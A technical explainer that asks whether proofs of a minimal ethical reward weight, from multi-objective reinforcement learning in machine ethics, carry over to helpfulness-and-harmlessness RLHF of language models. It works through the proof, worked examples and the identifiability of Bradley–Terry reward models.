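# Do weight guarantees from ethical Markov decision processes hold for multi-objective RLHF of language models?

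## Two ways of training on several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and giving its behavior a numerical score, called the reward. Most of the theory assumes a single reward, but real tasks tend to have several. For example, a reservoir operator wants to generate hydroelectric power and prevent floods, and the developer of an AI assistant wants answers that help the user and harm nobody. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a weight that someone has to choose, add the results and train on the sum.

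Two lines of research choose the reward weights differently. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, have used proofs to choose them. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) showed that under stated conditions, a large enough finite weight on an ethical reward makes only ethical behaviour optimal. Developers of large language models also combine rewards, usually one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but they generally choose the weights by trial. Both groups use the same weighted sum, but that alone does not show that the proof applies to language models.

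### Values, weights and fronts

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In a multi-objective MDP the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and so is the value of a policy. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define this value vector as the discounted total that the policy earns on average, objective by objective:

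$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the list of rewards that arrives at step $t$, and the average also runs over the starting states in $\mu$.

Value vectors often fail to rank policies from best to worst, because one policy may be better on helpfulness but worse on harmlessness. Linear scalarisation restores a ranking by scoring each policy by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, a sum with positive weights $\mathbf{w}$. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that a weighted sum of expected totals equals the expected total of the weighted sums, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which standard algorithms can solve. The proof about ethical weights relies on the fact that a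 finite MDP of this kind always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one action in each state.

Suppose an assistant receives requests, some of them dangerous, and has only three policies to choose from. The numbers in this example are invented. Helpfulness has weight 1 and harmlessness has weight $w$.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at $w=0.5$ | Sum at $w=1$ | Sum at $w=2$ |
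|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything in full | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give vague half-answers | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Decline anything risky | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

Below $w=1$ full answers win, above it declining wins, and at exactly 1 they tie. Half-answers never come first, whatever the weight. Yet neither of the other two policies is better than half-answers on both counts. In the vocabulary of the field, one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one, and the Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates. All three policies are on the front. The convex hull contains the policies that are optimal for at least one set of weights, and here it has only two members. (Geometers use "convex hull" for something slightly different, as Roijers and colleagues warn.)

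So a designer who tries every weight will still miss some defensible policies. The survey gives the example of a mine owner who prefers a site with two minerals to either of two richer sites with one mineral each, although no pair of prices makes the mixed site the most valuable. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) constructs a similar failure for deterministic policies. The limitation also matters in current work on ethical agents. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) pairs a game's own reward with a penalty of 10 for each violation, and notes that a sweep over weights can recover only points on the hull.

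Half-answers also drop off the Pareto front if the assistant can randomise. An assistant that tosses a coin at the outset between full answers and declining averages 6 and 4 on the two objectives, which beats half-answers on both. More generally, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that when the attainable returns form a polytope (a flat-sided solid), every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights.

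The example also shows that the weight needed to secure a given behaviour depends on the alternatives. If the half-answers' scores rise to 7 and 5 while the scores for declining stay the same, half-answers become the best choice for any $w$ between 0.6 and about 1.67. Declining then requires a weight above about 1.67, whereas before it required only a weight above 1.

### Ethics as one of the objectives

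Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the agent three rewards. $R_0$ is for its own task, $R_N$ penalizes norm violations, and $R_E$ rewards praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy has the highest possible value on both $R_N$ and $R_E$. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest value on $R_0$ among ethical policies. The designer looks for a weight $w$ such that every optimal policy for the combined reward $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$ is ethical-optimal. The minimal ethical weight is the threshold above which this holds. It is 1 in the table above, where declining is the most harmless policy.

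Language-model developers usually have one harmlessness score instead of separate scores for prohibitions and good deeds, but this difference is small. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the theorem for a single ethical reward with weights $(1, w)$. Also, if an ethical policy exists, the policies that maximize the sum $R_N + R_E$ are exactly the ethical ones. An ethical policy maximizes both rewards, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the two maxima, and any policy that reaches it must maximize both. Below, $R_{\text{eth}}$ denotes the single ethical reward.

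Multi-objective reinforcement learning is well established in machine ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the literature and listed thirteen works that use it, about as many as use ordinary single-reward methods. They also found that teams rarely shared test environments, many of which were small grid worlds. In the game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used, rubbish blocks an agent's path, and the agent should push it into a bin rather than throw it at its neighbour. The partial hull they computed for that game contains three policies, far fewer than a language model's would.

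### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. It then learns from worked examples to answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows these two stages and trains the model on human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the method used to train OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model as the standard recipe.

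First, people compare responses. They see a prompt $x$ with two or more responses and mark which one they prefer. Next, developers train a reward model, a network that gives any prompt and response a score $r(x,y)$. According to Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, most work fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

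$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

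The last step does not simply maximise the score. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that optimises hard against it will find responses that score well and read badly. So developers charge the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was when RLHF began. The objective, averaged over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, is

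$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the trained model gives. If the reference model splits evenly between two responses, a shift to 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37, and dropping one response has a divergence of 0.69. Always giving a response that the reference model gives one time in a million has a divergence of 13.8. The coefficient $\beta$ converts these figures into units of reward, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

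With two rewards, a weighted sum takes the place of $r$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_0(x,y) + w\,R_{\text{eth}}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Developers have applied the same idea to longer lists of objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe one group that trained on a linear combination of reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and another that traded off nineteen objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety. They also cite later work by Rodriguez-Soto's group as another use of the same framework, so the two lines of research share at least a vocabulary.

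### Prompts as states, responses as actions

To compare the two traditions one has to say what in the one corresponds to what in the other.

| | Ethical MDP | RLHF with two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's situation, such as a position on a grid | A prompt |
| Action | A single move | A complete response |
| Next state | Depends on the state and the move | None: the episode ends |
| Agent's own reward $R_0$ | Progress on its task | Helpfulness score |
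| Ethical reward $R_{\text{eth}}$ | Penalties for violations, rewards for praiseworthy acts | Harmlessness score |
| Origin of the rewards | A designer specifies them | Networks learn them from human judgements |
| Choice of $w$ | Computed from the values of the policies on the hull | Tuned |
| Pull towards a reference policy | None | KL penalty of strength $\beta$ |

The differences in the first three rows do not prevent the theorem from applying to RLHF. Lambert lists them as simplifications of the MDP: prompts come from a dataset, a response does not determine the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting, so $\gamma=1$. A problem with this one-step structure is called a contextual bandit. It is a special case of a many-step problem, and undiscounted totals cause no difficulty when every episode ends. The one-step structure even helps, because if a policy can respond to each prompt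 independently, its value on each objective is an average over separate choices, one for each prompt.

Conversations with several turns fit less neatly, since what the user writes next depends on what the model has just written. Lambert notes that one can model them as longer episodes. The ethical-weight theorem already covers sequences of actions, so these conversations are unlikely to make it fail. The differences in the lower rows of the table seem more likely to do so.

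### One token at a time

A language model generates a response one token at a time, which suggests a finer-grained MDP. In *From r to Q* (2024), the state is all the tokens so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is always the current text with that token appended. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) specifies that the episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-sentence token.

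On this view, people compared only finished responses, so the reward model learned to score only those. Every token therefore receives zero reward except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this sparse feedback. It makes training harder because, as *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) emphasizes, a label on a whole response gives little indication of which tokens made it better.

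For choosing weights, though, the two views are equivalent. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished responses. With $\gamma=1$, the token rewards add up to the score of the finished response, so every policy has the same value vector in both views, and the Pareto front and convex hull are also the same. The KL divergence also splits into a sum over tokens with the same expected total. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) likewise goes from a token-level process to a contextual bandit by setting the discount factor to 1.

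With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-token refusal would keep about 83% of its score and a 200-token answer about 14%, so the weights would trade off length as well as harm. With $\gamma = 1$, this problem does not arise, and treating the whole response as one action is safe.

### What would have to be true

Each response to a prompt has two scores, $R_0$ and $R_{\text{eth}}$. A policy is ethical-optimal if, for each prompt, it gives only responses with the highest $R_0$ among those with the highest $R_{\text{eth}}$. Is there a finite weight $w$ for which every policy that maximises the RLHF objective is ethical-optimal? If so, how large must it be, and is a $w$ that developers found by tuning large enough?

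Tuning alone cannot provide the theorem's guarantee. Hayes and colleagues say that designers usually assign numbers to build a combined reward, train, look at the behaviour, and revise the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process", because the designer sees results only for the weights that were tried. A weight chosen this way is supported only by the outputs that people inspected, whereas the theorem, where it applies, covers every optimal policy in every state.

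But its proof assumes a finite MDP, an agent that reaches an optimum, and a correct ethical reward. In RLHF, the number of possible responses is vast, the learned scores can be wrong, and the KL penalty means that the best policy generally keeps some probability on every response the reference model might have written. Some developers also replace the fixed weight, either by adjusting it during training or by averaging the parameters of separately trained models. Each of these differences affects a different step of the proof, so the question is which parts still apply.

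## The theorem that a finite ethical weight is enough

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar give the full proof in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a companion to the paper on designing ethical environments. The proof takes about half a page, most of which compares the scores of two policies.

### The ethical MDP

They start from an MDP with finitely many states and actions and give it two rewards, $R_0$ and $R_N + R_E$. The normative reward $R_N$ is never positive and the evaluative reward $R_E$ is never negative. Let $V_0^\pi(s)$, $V_N^\pi(s)$ and $V_E^\pi(s)$ be the discounted totals that policy $\pi$ earns on average from state $s$. In this notation, a policy is ethical if

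$$V_N^{\pi}(s)=\max_{\pi'}V_N^{\pi'}(s)\quad\text{and}\quad V_E^{\pi}(s)=\max_{\pi'}V_E^{\pi'}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Several policies may be ethical-optimal, but they all have the same value vector. Call it $(V_0^*, V_{\text{eth}}^*)$, where $V_{\text{eth}} = V_N + V_E$.

Under this definition, an agent that obeys every norm but passes up a good deed is not ethical. A single policy must maximise both $R_N$ and $R_E$, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose an agent could get rubbish into a bin only by first throwing it at a neighbour. The best policy for $R_E$ would break a norm, the best policy for $R_N$ would leave the bin empty, and no policy would be ethical. If the good deed were rewarded with 10 and the violation penalised by 10, the two would roughly cancel, and the sum would give the agent little reason to prefer either policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such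 cases by assuming that at least one ethical policy exists, citing the maxim that ought implies can.

With a single harmlessness score, this assumption always holds, because some policy in a finite MDP must have the highest score. But "ethical" then means only "highest-scoring", and whether that policy is actually ethical depends on the score.

### The proof, step by step

The theorem guarantees that if a finite ethical MDP has at least one ethical policy, some weight $w > 0$ makes every optimal policy for $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$ ethical-optimal.

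The proof covers only deterministic policies. This is enough in a finite MDP, because a randomised policy can be optimal only if every action it mixes is optimal. Finiteness already matters here, since with infinitely many actions there may always be a slightly better one and therefore no best one.

Now pick any weight $w$. If every optimal deterministic policy is ethical, only the last step remains. Otherwise some optimal policy $\rho$ is unethical, which means that at some state $s'$ it falls short of the ethical maximum:

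$$V_{\text{eth}}^{\rho}(s') < V_{\text{eth}}^{*}(s').$$

Raising the weight by $\varepsilon$ changes every policy's score at $s'$ by $\varepsilon$ times its ethical value there, so an ethical policy gains on $\rho$ by $\varepsilon$ times the shortfall. A large enough $\varepsilon$ therefore puts the ethical policy ahead, however much better $\rho$ does on the agent's own task. Further increases only widen the lead, so $\rho$ is not optimal at that weight or any higher one.

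That increase rules out one unethical policy, but each of the others may need a different increase, so the proof takes the largest. A largest increase exists because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. With six actions in each of ten states, for example, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. The whole theorem depends on this step. If there were infinitely many unethical policies, each might need only a finite increase, but the increases might have no upper limit, and then no finite weight would rule out all the policies.

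Only ethical policies now remain as candidates. They all have the same $V_{\text{eth}}$, so the weighted term is equal for all of them and they differ only in their value under $R_0$. Those with the highest value are the ethical-optimal policies. The proof again relies on finiteness, less visibly, to guarantee that some ethical policy has the highest $V_0$ among ethical policies.

### How large the weight must be

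So far the argument shows that a weight exists but gives no figure for it. To get one, compare the ethical-optimal policy with a single rival $\pi$ at a state $s$ where the rival falls short ethically. The ethical-optimal policy scores higher if

$$V_0^* + w\,V_{\text{eth}}^* > V_0^{\pi} + w\,V_{\text{eth}}^{\pi},$$

with all values taken at $s$. Rearranging gives a condition on $w$, and the largest such condition is the minimal ethical weight:

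$$w_{\min} = \max_{\pi,\,s}\;\frac{V_0^{\pi}(s) - V_0^*(s)}{V_{\text{eth}}^*(s) - V_{\text{eth}}^{\pi}(s)}.$$

The numerator is what the rival gains on the task, and the denominator is what it loses ethically. The maximum is taken over unethical policies and the states where they fall short ethically, since the denominator is zero elsewhere. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, build their weight from the same ratio and add a small positive number, because at exactly $w_{\min}$ the ethical policy ties with a rival. If every rival is also worse at the task, all the ratios are negative and any positive weight is enough.

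Only a large weight rules out a policy that gains a lot on the task for a small ethical loss, so minor lapses can determine the threshold even when serious ones are possible. A designer who cannot compute the values can use a cruder bound. If task totals never differ by more than $M$, and every unethical policy falls short ethically by at least $\delta$ at some state, any weight above $M/\delta$ is enough.

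Every weight above the minimum has the same optimal policies, so the theorem gives no reason to choose a small one. The 2021 work favors a small weight in order to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning, and the 2023 paper does so because it assumes that a designer has to pay for the incentives.

### The Public Civility Game

The game with the rubbish and the bin has two agents, which start side by side on a small grid. The left agent can move or push the rubbish forward, left or right, which makes six actions. The right agent follows a fixed route but has a 50% chance of pausing on its first step. The left agent's own reward is 20 when it arrives and −1 for every other step. Pushing the rubbish into a bin earns an ethical reward of 10, and pushing it into the other agent's cell costs 10. The discount factor is 0.7. The three policies that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues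 found on the partial hull compare as follows:

| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_{\text{eth}}$ | Score at $w=0.5$ | Score at $w=0.71$ | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | 2.17 | 1.12 | $w$ is below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.282 | $w$ is between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | 1.79 | 2.294 | $w$ is above 0.7 |

The unethical agent throws the rubbish out of its way without regard for its neighbour. The regimented agent never hits its neighbour, and the ethical agent always uses the bin. The rewards are consistent with the unethical agent arriving on its fourth step and the ethical agent on its sixth. They are also consistent with the regimented agent taking five steps in half the games, and binning the rubbish and taking six steps in the other half.

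Compared with the ethical policy, the unethical policy gains 4.08 on the task and loses 7.4 ethically, a ratio of 0.55. The regimented policy gains only 0.84 but loses only 1.2, a ratio of 0.7. The threshold is therefore 0.7, set by the regimented policy, which breaks no norms and falls short only by missing a good deed. Stopping the agent from hitting anyone takes a weight of 0.52.

The 2021 paper then trained an agent at $w = 0.71$ with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The agent's values settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in under 1,500 episodes, as the theorem predicts for an agent that reaches the optimum. But at that weight the ethical policy beats the regimented one by only 0.012, or about half a percent of its score, so an algorithm that got within 1% of the best score could have ended on either policy. A designer who expects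 the learner to end on a policy within $\eta$ of the optimum can add $\eta$ to the numerator of every ratio to allow for this. With $\eta = 0.1$, the game would need a weight of about 0.78.

The threshold also depends on units. Suppose the designer gives 1 for the bin and −1 for hitting the neighbour, instead of 10 and −10. Nothing about the game or the three behaviours changes, but the ethical policy now has the values (0.59, 0.24) and the regimented one (1.43, 0.12). The threshold becomes

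$$\frac{1.43 - 0.59}{0.24 - 0.12} = 7.$$

A designer who kept the weight of 0.71 in the new units would get the unethical policy, which would score 4.3, compared with 1.5 for the regimented policy and 0.8 for the ethical one. So interpreting a weight requires knowing the scale of both rewards. The threshold doubles when the task reward is doubled and halves when the ethical reward is doubled.

### Computing the hull

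Finding the threshold requires the value vectors on the hull. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, the best total found so far, and updates it from the values of the states that can follow. Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008, keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead. In each round, for every action, it averages the vectors available at the next states, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, then discounts the results and adds the immediate rewards. It pools the vectors from all actions and keeps only those that are best for at least one choice of weights. It repeats this until the sets stop changing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider only weights of the form $(1, w)$, which leaves fewer vectors to keep. By their account, the algorithm takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary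 value iteration, where $n$ is the number of policies on the hull.

Once the hull is computed, the designer can find the threshold weight from the two hull vectors with the highest ethical values. In the earlier example of an AI assistant, declining scored (2, 8), half-answers (5, 3) and full answers (10, 0). Half-answers have the second-highest harmlessness, but they are not on the hull, and comparing them with declining gives a threshold of 0.6, which is too low. Comparing declining with full answers, which are on the hull, gives the correct threshold of 1. If there are several possible starting states, the designer solves one inequality for each and uses the largest threshold.

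By this point the designer already has the ethical-optimal policy, because it is one of the policies on the hull. The weight is therefore useful mainly when the person who sets the rewards does not control the agent that learns from them, or wants an ordinary learning algorithm to find the policy unaided.

### Several values in order

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that must respect more than one value, some of which may matter more than others. Their 2023 workshop paper gives an earlier version of the method, in which designers rank the values and treat the agent's own goal as one more value, called achievement, which may not come first. An ethical policy does as well as possible on the top value, then as well as possible on the next among the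 policies that tie, and so on down the list. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way.

The proof is by induction, and the two-value case repeats the ratio argument. For more values, the proof first combines the lower ones into one reward with suitable weights, then weighs the top value against that reward. As worded in 2023, this step has a gap. The combined reward must correctly rank the policies that tie on the top value, but the induction guarantees only that the policy that maximizes this reward overall is the right one. The gap is easy to close by keeping only the actions that are optimal for the top value at each state and choosing the lower weights within that smaller MDP. This MDP is still finite, so the theorem holds.

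An example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues has one state, four actions and three values. The table lists the actions from best to worst in lexicographic order.

| Action | Top value | Middle value | Lowest value | Score with weights 100, 10, 1 | Score with weights 0.25, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 8.5 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 8.75 |

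The paper's weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce the whole ranking. The much smaller weights in the last column also put A first, which is all the theorem requires. But they put D, the worst action, second, only 0.25 behind A. Weights close to the minimum guarantee only that the best action ranks first, so a learner that falls slightly short of the optimum could choose the worst action.

The 2023 method chooses the weights by linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear function subject to linear constraints. The constraints require the ethical policy's weighted total to exceed that of every other policy on the hull by at least a small margin. All weights must be positive, and achievement has weight 1. The program minimises the ethical policy's weighted total within these constraints.

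The paper tests this on a simulated car that has to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy ground. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last. The hull contains 14 policies. The ethical one scores 6 for achievement and has no penalties, while the policy that maximizes only achievement scores 10 and has average penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The program returns weights of 1 for achievement and 0.75 and 0.55 for the two ethical values, and a Q-learning agent then learns the ethical policy. Both ethical values rank above achievement but have smaller weights, because the weights convert between reward scales and are little guide to importance.

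These weights also don't have to be the smallest possible. The ethical policy scores zero on both safety and comfort, so its weighted total is 6 whatever weights those two get. The program minimises this total, which is constant in this example, so any weights that satisfy the constraints are a solution.

Computing time is the larger obstacle. The 2023 paper measured it on an artificial grid world with one dimension per objective, using a 12-core machine. These are the average times for a grid with seven cells per side:

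| Objectives | States | Computing the hull | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds | About a millisecond |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | About 2 milliseconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | About 5 milliseconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | About 13 milliseconds |

Each added objective multiplies the number of states by seven, but the running time by about 8, then 14, then 25. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and objectives tested in the paper, 13 took more than ten hours. A language model with one helpfulness score and one harmlessness score has only two objectives, which reduces the computation. But it has far more possible prompts and responses than these grids have states and actions.

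Some researchers avoid weights when one objective must always come first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example and argues that there is in general no straightforward way to encode such a task in one reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to favour a less important objective. Its algorithms keep the rewards separate and learn a policy that maximises the first, then the second among the policies that remain, and so on. The paper's argument is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a weight for each finite MDP but no single weight for all of them. For any fixed weight, one can construct an MDP in which the reward for a less important objective is large enough to outweigh the ethical one. Keeping the rewards separate avoids having to find a new weight for each environment.

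### Policies off the hull

Weighted sums miss policies off the hull, such as the half-answers in the assistant example, but the theorem only needs the ethical-optimal policy to be optimal for some weight, and the proof establishes that it is. The ratio test compares that policy with each rival separately, whether or not the rival is on the hull. Against declining, half-answers have a ratio of 0.6 and full answers a ratio of 1, so declining beats both at any weight above 1.

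With one starting state, only a policy on the hull can set the threshold $w_{\min}$. The rival with the largest ratio ties with the ethical-optimal policy at that weight, and no other policy scores higher there. The rival is therefore optimal for at least one weight and so lies on the hull.

The missing policies matter to a designer who wants a compromise. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir consider organisations such as fire departments, whose protocols must serve several values that may conflict. They assume only that doing better on one value is preferable when no other value gets worse. So they compute the whole Pareto front and leave the choice to the organisation, which can then pick a protocol that no set of weights would have produced.

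### What the proof assumes

The theorem guarantees ethical-optimal behaviour under six conditions:

1. **The rewards are correct and known.** The proof takes $R_0$, $R_N$ and $R_E$ as given. If $R_E$ rewards the wrong acts, a large weight makes the agent pursue the wrong acts more reliably.
2. **States and actions are finite in number.** This ensures that an optimal policy exists and that one of the ratios is the largest.
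3. **An ethical policy exists.** Some policy must reach the maximum of $R_N$ and of $R_E$ at once. A single ethical reward meets this condition automatically in a finite MDP.
4. **The agent finds an exact optimum.** The theorem covers optimal policies only. Near the threshold, an unethical policy can score almost as well as the best one.
5. **There is no regulariser.** A regulariser is an extra term that rewards or penalises the policy for something other than the stated objectives, such as the KL penalty in RLHF. The inequality behind the ratio contains only the two rewards, so an extra term can change which policy wins.
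6. **Returns are additive and expected.** A policy's score must be a weighted sum of its average totals. A designer who judges policies by their worst episode, or combines the objectives in a non-linear way, needs a different argument.

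## Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

The weight theorem assumes both rewards are known. In RLHF, developers estimate them from human comparisons, so any weight they compute depends on how much comparisons can determine about a reward and on how far the estimate is from the true reward.

### Why developers separated the two judgements

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic collected. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one set, they asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Reward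 models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, which suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict.

Bai and colleagues, however, trained one reward model on a mixture of both datasets instead of combining two scores with a weight. The model learned to score helpful answers higher in ordinary conversations and polite refusals higher when requests were harmful. In such a model, the proportions of the mixture serve as the weight, although larger reward models were much less sensitive to them. A designer cannot apply the theorem by raising $w$, because the model has no separate harmlessness term to multiply.

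The harmlessness data was also lopsided, because workers kept choosing the more harmful response and their conversations drifted towards worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. It is also a drawback for the theorem, which relies on accurate scores at the harmless end of the scale, where the best response has to rank above its closest alternatives.

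Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness on the same responses. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately on the two criteria. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels and 362,000 comparisons on each criterion. Annotators agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree 50% of the time.

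### What comparisons leave open

Given a set of comparisons, developers fit the helpfulness model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred. If the preferred response leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the preferred response trails by two points it is 2.13.

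The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant $b(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine this constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. With a fixed weight $w$, the constant adds $w\,b(x)$ to the combined score of every response to the prompt, so the ranking and the best policy stay the same. But a limit on harmfulness does depend on the constant, because a shift of one point can move every response to a prompt from one side of the limit to the other.

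Long conversations are an exception if a reward model scores every turn. The constant can then depend on everything written so far, including the assistant's own replies, so a policy could raise its total reward by steering conversations towards contexts with large constants. The policy has no such influence when one score covers a single response to a given prompt.

Comparisons fix the scale of a score, but that scale depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose the real difference in harm between two responses is $\Delta u$ and annotators pick the less harmful one with probability $\sigma(k\,\Delta u)$, where $k$ is larger for more reliable annotators. With enough data, the fitted gap approaches $k\,\Delta u$. For a real difference of 1, annotators with $k=2$ choose correctly 88% of the time and produce a gap of 2 points, while annotators with $k=0.5$ choose correctly 62% of the time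 and produce a gap of half a point. The second group's scores therefore need a weight four times as large to produce the same behaviour.

The agreement rates in BeaverTails give a rough idea of typical gaps. If all comparisons were equally hard and annotators judged independently, 61% agreement would mean that each annotator picks the more harmless response about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.0. For helpfulness, the gap would be about 1.1. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so many of the gaps must be smaller than these estimates.

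Training also affects the scale of a reward model's scores. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. No finite gap minimizes the loss, so the final scale depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still need different weights.

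| Change to the harmlessness score | Weight needed for the same behaviour | Limit needed for the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Add $b$ to all responses to a prompt | Unchanged | Shifts by $b$ on that prompt |
| Multiply all scores by $k > 0$ | Divided by $k$ | Multiplied by $k$, so a limit of zero stays put |

### Fixing the zero point

To use a limit, developers need information beyond comparisons. Dai and colleagues get it from safety labels. Their cost model $C$ gives higher scores to more harmful responses, so $-C$ plays the part of $R_{\text{eth}}$. In each comparison $y_w$ is now the more harmful response, and a label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The loss is

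$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Dai and colleagues explain the second term as a comparison with an imaginary response $y_0$ on the boundary of safety, which has a cost of zero. Harmful responses count as worse than $y_0$ and harmless ones as better. The labels therefore remove the freedom to add a constant to the costs of all responses to a prompt.

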